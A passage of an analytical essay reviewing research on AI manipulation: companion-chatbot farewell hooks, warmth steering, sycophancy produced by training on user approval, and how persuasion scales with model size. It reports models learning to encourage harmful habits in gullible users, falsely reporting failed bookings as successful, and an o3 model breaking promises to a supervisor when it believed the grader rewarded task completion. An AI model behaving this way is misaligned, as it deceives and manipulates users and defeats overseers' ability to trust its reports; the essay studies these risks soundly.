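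The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective hook kept people for about 80 extra seconds. Some of the extra messages were also almost inevitable, because anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to write back. And participants were leaving because a pop-up told them that their required time was over and that they would now say goodbye, not because they had chosen to leave.

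Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five replies, perhaps because people stayed to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one participant who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" when Jessie had just grabbed them by the arm.

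Guilt explained none of the effect. The neediest line, "Please don't leave, I need you!", was the least effective of the five, and the most effective one worked through curiosity, which is not the feeling that most worries people about companion apps. But guilt usually depends on a relationship, and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. The Harvard Gazette reports that in an earlier study by De Freitas, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. The plea might work much better on people in such relationships.

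A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hook works better after people have talked with the AI for longer. It made no difference whether the conversation before the goodbye lasted 5 minutes or 15. That fits an appeal to curiosity, which doesn't depend on friendship, but ten extra minutes are little evidence of how months of daily conversation would affect an appeal to guilt.

The last column of the table gives some indication of how each tactic could harm a company. The needy and physically restraining replies made people much more inclined to quit the app, to warn others about it and to think that its maker deserved a lawsuit. The hook, which was the most effective tactic, had no measurable effect on any of these, although people did rate it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. People stated these intentions about a fictional app after reading two lines of text, and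 real users may be more or less forgiving. The research is a Harvard Business School working paper. In a summary for a talk in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

### Turning warmth up and down

A goodbye is a single moment, whereas a companion's manner affects every conversation. Kirk and colleagues changed a chatbot's manner for a month with their steering vector. To make it, they had three language models write thousands of exchanges, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Training then searched for numbers that made the warm reply more likely when added, and the cold reply more likely when subtracted. At one layer of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, the calculation is:

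new activity = old activity + λ × vector

The researchers set the multiplier λ to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it claims to have feelings and experiences and shows a personal interest in the user, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

They also checked whether turning the dial changed the model's other abilities. On most of 12 standard tests, covering skills such as reasoning, mathematics and coding, scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. This makes the study an unusually good test of the effect of design when capability is fixed. However, sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting colder than any in the trials to 89% at one warmer than any, so flattery may account for part of the apparent effect of friendliness.

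The two trials included 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 took part in the four-week trial, and 1,506 had one session and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the dial setting and whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics.

Every Friday, people in the four-week trial rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those with a warm version of the chatbot scored on average 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with a cold one. Attachment was highest at the moderate setting, +0.5, so this average probably understates the effect of moderate warmth. Ratings of how engaging the chatbot was and how much it seemed like a friend also peaked at +0.5.

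Sadness at parting grew by about two points a week with every version, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be a response to the study ending. When the researchers announced that the servers would shut down and offered a last conversation, 44% of participants used some of their own time to say goodbye. On average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so, because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

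Meanwhile, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, as people came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Warm conversations improved people's mood a little more at the time, but this benefit shrank too. After a month, the researchers found no difference between warm and cold versions in people's emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

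So people became sadder to part from the chatbot even as they found it less engaging, and it did them no measurable good or harm. For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness at parting rose, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. When the warm version also discusses personal matters, the estimate is one more person for every 11.

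Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 points for warmth. This is good evidence for the deployment view, because a company strongly influences the topic through what it says its product is for.

Companions aren't necessarily habit-forming, however. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chats with a companion to daily word games. In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, but only 22% of the companion group said they had kept chatting. In the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), De Freitas accordingly warns against treating companion apps as inherently addictive. Word games may be easier to fit into a day, but the result still suggests that a companion needs some further feature,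 or a particular kind of user, to become strongly habit-forming.

Records of real use suggest what such features might be. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of chatbot users, many of whom had exchanged very large numbers of messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is a correlation, and infatuated users would talk for longer anyway.

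Neither of the main experiments tested the case that worries people most, in which someone spends a month with a warm companion chatbot and it then begs them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues sent manipulative messages to people who had no relationship with the chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues had people form relationships with a chatbot that never pleaded with them to stay. The effect of combining the two could be much larger than either experiment suggests, or people might find begging as off-putting as they found the warmest setting. Ethics approval for such an experiment would be hard to get.

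### Whether companies can change the design, and will

Companies clearly have the technical means to stop their apps from manipulating users who say goodbye. A developer could detect most goodbyes with a list of phrases like the one De Freitas and colleagues compiled, and have the app answer with a plain farewell. Flourish shows that an app can let people go. Replika once removed erotic role-play from its product, which shows how much a company can alter a companion. But users reacted with something like grief. It is much easier for a company to be restrained from the start, because withdrawing a feature after users have become attached may hurt the people the company means to protect.

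Deciding what to change is harder, because De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative farewells came from the developers' instructions, fine-tuning or the way the model was optimised, or whether the designers knew about them. A filter on farewells would work whatever the cause, but it wouldn't stop other forms of pressure. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man said he felt a bit down, talked about it and then said he felt better. His companion answered "Tell me more about how you're feeling now?" and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. ELIZA also asked people to say more, but only to conceal its lack of understanding.

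Another participant's AI companion sent him off to school kindly and said it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone. An audit of farewells might well pass that reply because it doesn't delay him, even though it sets an expectation that he will come back.

The usual tool, the system prompt, is also rather weak. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through, for instance to talk as if they were close friends, models that relied on a prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Lonely users may therefore be able to get a chatbot to act like a close friend even if the company has told it to keep a polite distance. But steering requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model from another developer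 normally doesn't have.

A company's ability to change a design also doesn't give it a reason to do so. De Freitas said in Karpas's programme that if an app has the incentive, "then the app will be the one that decides", unless users notice what it is doing. The problem looks worse in his data, where users barely penalised the hook that held them longest. If one company drops such hooks and its rivals keep them, the rivals get the longer conversations and probably the revenue. Competition would also tend to remove the crude guilt trips, which people resent, and keep the subtler tactics.

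The results of the month-long trial are a partial reply. The advantage of warm versions shrank by more than half over 20 conversations, so a company that judges its designs by first impressions will overestimate how much its customers value warmth. A company that relies on subscriptions lasting years might lose less by limiting warmth than it fears. But people who had used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, so a product can still be good business even as people enjoy it less.

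Each company can change its design, but competition may keep the industry as a whole from doing so. This is compatible with the deployment view, since the risk can come from companies' design decisions whether or not they make them wisely. But a safe outcome may need rules that bind competitors equally, which is one argument for laws on companion apps.

### Models that are warm before anyone deploys them

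Another objection is that relationship-seeking has risen even in models that nobody had given a companion's persona. Kirk and colleagues found that it rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. If this continues, a company that changes only the version of its model will gradually get a warmer product.

Defenders of the deployment view can answer that warmth isn't capability. The steered Llama was about equally able at every setting in the trials, and developers could presumably train a very strong model to be reserved. The rise in warmth therefore looks like the result of choices, most likely in post-training, which can be reversed. This answer is sound, but it means the deployment view is no longer only about the product and its owner. Every product built on the model inherits those choices, so rules that apply only to products would miss part of the cause.

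A similar difficulty is that many people apparently seek companionship from general-purpose assistants rather than dedicated companion apps. In a survey before the four-week trial, a third of the participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion. Banning manipulative farewells in companion apps would do nothing for people who use only general-purpose assistants.

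This weakens the narrow version of the view, in which the danger comes from a few irresponsible apps. It is compatible with the broader version, because a general assistant is also a deployment, with a default tone, a memory and a company that can see roughly what people use it for. Some large providers already let users choose between a warm and a more businesslike manner. But the company does not choose its audience. It can decide not to advertise to lonely people and still have many lonely users, because so many people use the product.

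### How far the conclusion follows

The premises together show that design can make a large difference to the risk from a model of a given ability. This is enough to reject the claim that nothing can be done until models become less persuasive. But it does not show that deployment *decides* the risk, because the experiments held the model fixed to isolate the effect of design, and so could not detect how much a more capable model would add. Researchers would have to vary both the model and the design to compare their effects. Studies of persuasion suggest that model size matters only a little, but they mostly measure political arguments rather than appeals to affection or guilt.

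If a fixed sentence can keep people from leaving, a system that picks the right sentence for each person might do considerably better, so the premise about weak systems can also count against the conclusion. The farewell experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of reply matters. People sent about 1.7 further messages on average when researchers randomly assigned them one of five manipulative replies, and would have averaged 3.6 if everyone had received the most effective one. Any company can find its most effective reply by testing a few versions on its users with the model it already has. It is harder to tell from a conversation whether a particular user will stay out of curiosity or guilt, and a more capable model would probably be better at that.

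## Manipulation that nobody asked for: training models on user approval

Training can find the replies that work best on users without anyone writing versions to test. If a developer rewards a model for replies that people like, or that keep them talking, the model may learn to manipulate users even though no instruction, persona or product plan called for it. This risk doesn't fit neatly under either capability or deployment, because the developer chose the reward but not the behavior the model learned from it.

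### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. The developer has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them with reward signals, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the developer decides how much each signal counts.

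Developers can train a model directly on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Alternatively, they can have people compare pairs of replies, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The reward model can then score replies that no person has seen.

Neither method measures whether a reply helped anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why ratings mislead. People like to hear that they are right. They rate a reply at once, though its harm may take weeks to appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot did. Flattery can therefore score well, and emotional pressure could too if longer conversations are rewarded. The "one more thing" hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested would have scored higher than a plain goodbye under any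 reward that counted minutes or messages.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training shifts a model's behaviour. In their idealised version of the process, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how hard training pushes towards high reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores every agreeing reply half a point higher than every correction. The table shows what happens with these invented numbers.

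| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 8 | 55 | 93% |

If the half-point gap were zero, the share would stay at 20% however strong the optimisation. Optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

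Real human ratings seem to have only a small bias of this kind. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons. In the one with the largest bias, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so raters don't simply teach models to flatter. But the table shows that hard optimisation can turn a modest gap into a large change.

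Developers also use language models as graders, which can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The request didn't mention agreement, but the rubric for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each rubric and on its opposite. Models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on the opposites, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3 points after 1,000. Even the larger difference is small, and rubrics for randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

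### Two gullible users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues showed early on that training on user approval can produce behavior well beyond flattery. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the model with a thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings, then repeated the process.

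In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The remaining settings covered political opinions and advice about trying something harmful for the first time. The model was almost entirely well behaved at first, apart from some of its advice. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users' destructive habits and told people that failed bookings had gone through.

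Not everyone would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sensible advice, and a few rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The model saw a short background for each user, which hinted at whether the person was independent, or gullible and over-reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the backgrounds no longer described anyone as gullible.

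The formula may explain why a small minority of users is enough to produce manipulation. It applies separately to each prompt, so if a model can distinguish two kinds of user, good ratings from 98 sensible users out of 100 don't restrain what it says to the other two. If the model couldn't distinguish them, it would have to treat everyone alike, and encouraging drug use would lose far more approval than it gained.

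The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it taught the model a tactic that was harder to detect. Instead of lying about bookings, the model began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

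Ordinary tests would have missed much of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were gullible. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the therapist still encouraged harmful habits. A tester who samples typical users is unlikely to find behaviour that appears only with unusual ones.

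The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this doesn't settle whether such a model intends to manipulate anyone.

All the users in the study were simulated. The researchers decided what each would reward, and they assumed the 2% figure rather than measuring it in real people. The study is therefore strong evidence of what training does when feedback is exploitable, but weak evidence of how much real feedback is exploitable.

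### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About half a year later, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, more specific explanation, it said it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

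The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. The appeal of warm chatbots faded in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which is another reason to distrust first impressions.

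OpenAI quickly reversed the update. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which it said removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials had good results.

GPT-4o itself stayed available longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but many paying users protested, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. Their protests resembled the reaction of Replika's users to the removal of erotic role-play. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the model was also the subject of lawsuits.

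OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested a similar effect on 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to elicit agreement, so rates in real use may be quite different.

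### Warmth, agreement and their effects on people

Models can also become sycophantic without being trained on user approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used no reward. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the models factual and medical questions with clear answers.

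The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. (The abstract gives a higher figure, 10 to 30 points.) The difference grew to about 12 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly did not fall, so the models hadn't simply become less able. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the extra errors. Requesting warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect.

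A developer who wants only a kinder tone may therefore get a model that is less willing to correct a sad person. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, and that models learn this pattern.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement from AI affects people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had said the writer behaved badly, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

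In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those given the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts and found larger effects on people's judgments.

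Making the replies friendlier, without changing whose side they took, had no significant effect on people's judgments. A warm tone may therefore do little harm by itself, but training a model to sound warm can also make it agree with users more, which does cause harm. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair. Flattery that passes for a neutral opinion comes close to manipulation, even under definitions that require manipulation to be hidden.

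The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from being told off. Cheng and colleagues also argue that users' preference for agreeable answers feeds back into training and makes models more sycophantic. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's account, but they didn't test it.

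### Learning to please the grader

A model can become sycophantic without any representation of who is rating it, because flattering replies score well in training and so become more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked more generally for models whose behaviour depends on what they believe the grader wants.

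The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, saved at different points in one training run. They trained copies of each version on invented memos, articles and similar documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For another, the documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and later choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

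| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed would earn a reward. A second task, which involved falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Later versions also sided more strongly with the grader on questions of coding style, which have no right answer, but their preferences between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

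These were coding tasks with automated graders, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens when the grader is a person with a thumbs-up button. If it did, the problem would be harder to fix than ordinary sycophancy. Penalising flattery could teach the model only that flattery is no longer rewarded, and the model could then learn some other behaviour that is.

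### Whose fault is the reward?

On the deployment view, all this depends on what companies choose to reward. OpenAI added a training signal, disliked the result and reversed the change within days. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Developers also get very different results. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without user profiles, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the 14 models. One user profile raised it by 21 points in GPT-4o mini but by only 0.3 in Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, so a highly capable model evidently doesn't have to be sycophantic.

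The weak point is that OpenAI didn't know what effect its choice would have. Anyone at the company can read a system prompt that instructs a companion chatbot to beg, but a slightly heavier weight on thumbs-up ratings looks harmless until people use the model. Williams and colleagues' failed remedies also suggest that a company may be free to change its reward and still not know which change would help.

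The capability view starts from what a better optimiser does with a flawed reward. Shapira and colleagues show that rare replies with very high scores can dominate as optimisation gets stronger. In another invented example, every correction scores 1 point. Most flattering replies score 0.8, but one in a hundred is so well judged that it scores 3. Corrections still score higher on average, so a check on average scores would find nothing wrong. If flattery starts at 20% of replies, weak optimisation (β = 1) reduces it to 18%, but stronger optimisation (β = 3) raises it to 53%, most of it the exceptional kind, without any change to the company's reward.

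A stronger model might also write such replies more often and need fewer clues to recognise which users they work on. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the grader's influence grew as training went on.

The idea that more capable models will be more manipulative is still largely a prediction. The model that learned to single out gullible users had only 8 billion parameters, so great capability wasn't necessary. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they tuned those runs less carefully and couldn't show that size made it worse. They expect stronger optimisers to produce more effective manipulation, but when they tried training over longer conversations, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Better models may also be better graders, and so catch flattery that GPT-4o mini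 would miss.

The formula multiplies the bias in the reward by the strength of optimisation, so training does damage only if there is some bias, but enough training makes even a slight bias very damaging. Developers who rely on human approval are unlikely to remove the bias completely for every kind of user. The deployment view is therefore right about the source of the fault, but companies will need increasingly accurate rewards as their training methods improve. If training improves faster than the reward, the capability view will describe the result better.

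### An experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could train small, medium and large models from one family on the same feedback, with the same method and for several lengths of time, then repeat the training with a corrected reward. If the choice of reward matters most, the correction should work about equally well at every size. If capability matters more, manipulation under the flawed reward should rise with size, and a correction that works on the small model should begin to fail on the large one. It would be especially useful to know whether larger models single out vulnerable users when those users are rarer or the clues about them are fainter.

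Simulated users are enough for a first attempt, but measuring how much real feedback rewards manipulation requires data from real users. Developers already have some of that data. OpenAI could compare the ratings people gave the withdrawn update with what the same people said about its advice a month later. It could also check whether replies that a few users loved would have alarmed most others.

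## Does persuasive power grow with the model?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran something close to that experiment for political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), they compared 19 language models of very different sizes and also varied the models' training and prompting.

Its 76,977 participants were adults in the UK. They rated their agreement with a position on a British political issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. The study covered 707 issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, over about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that participants ended up 10 points closer to the model's side than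 the control group did.

### Bigger models with the same training

The researchers measured a model's size by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its pre-training. For the open-weight models this is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and needed about 7 × 10²¹ operations. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, needed about 64,000 times as many, by an outside estimate.

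The researchers trained a set of open-weight models to chat using the same 100,000 example conversations, so that the effect of size would not be confused with the effect of different training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points of persuasion. Across all the models, including those that companies had finished training in their own ways, it added 1.59 points.

The overall trend predicts a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute grows by nearly five factors of ten from the smallest model to the largest, so the predicted gain across that range is about 7.6 points. Most of the effects in the study were around 10 points, so a tiny model is a much worse persuader than a huge one. But further gains from size are increasingly hard to achieve, since each additional 1.59 points requires ten times as much compute as the last.

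Among models that companies had finished training themselves, persuasiveness rose by only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the data fit anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.9. That range includes the overall trend and is too wide to show that size has no effect at the frontier, as is sometimes reported. But the slope was significantly flatter than the one for models with identical training, and individual scores did not consistently rise with compute. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok-3 at 9.1, although outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much compute and Grok-3 about twelve times as much.

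Tests in which models try to manipulate other models have had similar results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that models with more parameters were not always better at swaying a simulated vote, and that models built to reason at length had no consistent advantage. Models may not respond to the same pressures as people, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on humans.

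### What training and prompts add

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive without making them bigger.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Reward model picks each reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks each reply, companies' own models | 0.63 |
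| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, rather than which ones they would like. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

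Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is probably right in practice, but their small model relied on a large one, a retrained GPT-4o, as the reward model that chose its words. The result would be more worrying if an equally small reward model had worked as well.

Training the models only to imitate successful conversations had almost no effect. Imitation worked better for Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments to teach it to prefer the stronger. The study's 835 American participants read either a neutral text or texts from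 one of these versions or from GPT-4, on ten political questions.

Training on arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, and the last stage of training added almost nothing. The GPT-4 result is hard to trust. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, which would mean that a small, specialised model outperformed a large, general one. But this conflicts with most other research, and a follow-up analysis in the same paper puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral text. The study also never tested the small model before its conspiracy training, so some of the gain may have come from undoing damage caused by that training.

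The most persuasive prompt in the *Science* study told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two prompts did worse than the basic one: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the user's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the user's views before arguing. Giving the model information about the user, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, never added as much as one point.

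### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest difference in persuasiveness was between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. In a direct comparison, the March version was 3.50 points more persuasive, even though the two are thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in post-training, which the researchers didn't control. The March version predates the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

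The trend for size lets us express this gap as compute. If ten times the compute adds 1.59 points, then 3.50 points correspond to

3.50 ÷ 1.59 = 2.2 factors of ten, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160

So a few months of changes to training increased persuasion as much as making the model about 160 times larger would have, if the trend held.

The figure of 160 is only a rough estimate, because small changes in the slope change it enormously. The slope could plausibly be as low as 1.07 points, which gives about 1,900 times the compute, or as high as 2.13, which gives about 44 times. The slope for identically trained models gives about 80 times. The nearly flat slope for companies' own models, which is arguably the right one for GPT-4o, gives a number in the tens of billions. A model with 160 times GPT-4o's compute would also be about 13 times larger than anything in the study, and nobody knows whether the trend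 continues that far. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that there may be psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded.

The safer conclusion is that post-training can affect persuasiveness more than any increase in size a company is likely to make in one step. The UK AI Security Institute, which led the research, also emphasizes post-training over size in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*

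Every model in the study was instructed to persuade, so the scores measure capability, and the newer GPT-4o had more of it. The result therefore isn't a clear point for the deployment view, even though companies choose how to train their models. It undermines the version of the capability view that focuses on model size, but not the broader view that the risk comes from what models can do. It also makes capability harder to track, because a model can become much more persuasive without any change in its size or even its name. The 27% gain from a better prompt is clearer evidence for the deployment view.

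### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Researchers can also look for growth by comparing successive generations of models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. They conclude that recent gains in general capability are substantially increasing models' political persuasiveness.

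In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 43-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed it with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots also argued against a $15 minimum wage. The video on that subject failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the participants. The chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video.

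The comparison changes the medium as well as the speaker. A typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and answered objections in a chat that could last more than eight minutes, while the person in the video had 43 seconds and couldn't respond to viewers. On immigration, the chatbots' effect was 50% larger than the video's. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message by the same model. Conversation alone could therefore explain the chatbots' whole advantage on immigration, even if the AI was no better at persuading than the person in the video.

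Chen and colleagues could reply that an earlier study in a similar setting, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. If conversation were the whole explanation, the older model should also have been more persuasive than humans. But that study had different participants, and an effect can be significant in one study and not in another even if its size hardly differs.

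Their second experiment, in November 2025, is a better test because it included newer models from three of the same companies. However, the first experiment included people who already agreed with the chatbot, whereas the second matched each participant with a chatbot that argued against their opinion. People who already agree can't be won over, so this difference alone might change the measured effects. Both experiments used Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how many percentage points each model added to its side, and how much more each company's result changed than Grok's did.

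| Model in August → model in November | August | November | Change relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For in-state tuition** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 31.4 | +8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 25.2 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 19.0 | 22.5 | +3.2 |
| Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 19.1 | – |
| **Against a $15 minimum wage** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.9 | 16.2 | +2.8 |
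| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 14.1 | 13.4 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 11.7 | 14.0 | +4.8 |
| Grok 4 both times | 12.7 | 10.2 | – |

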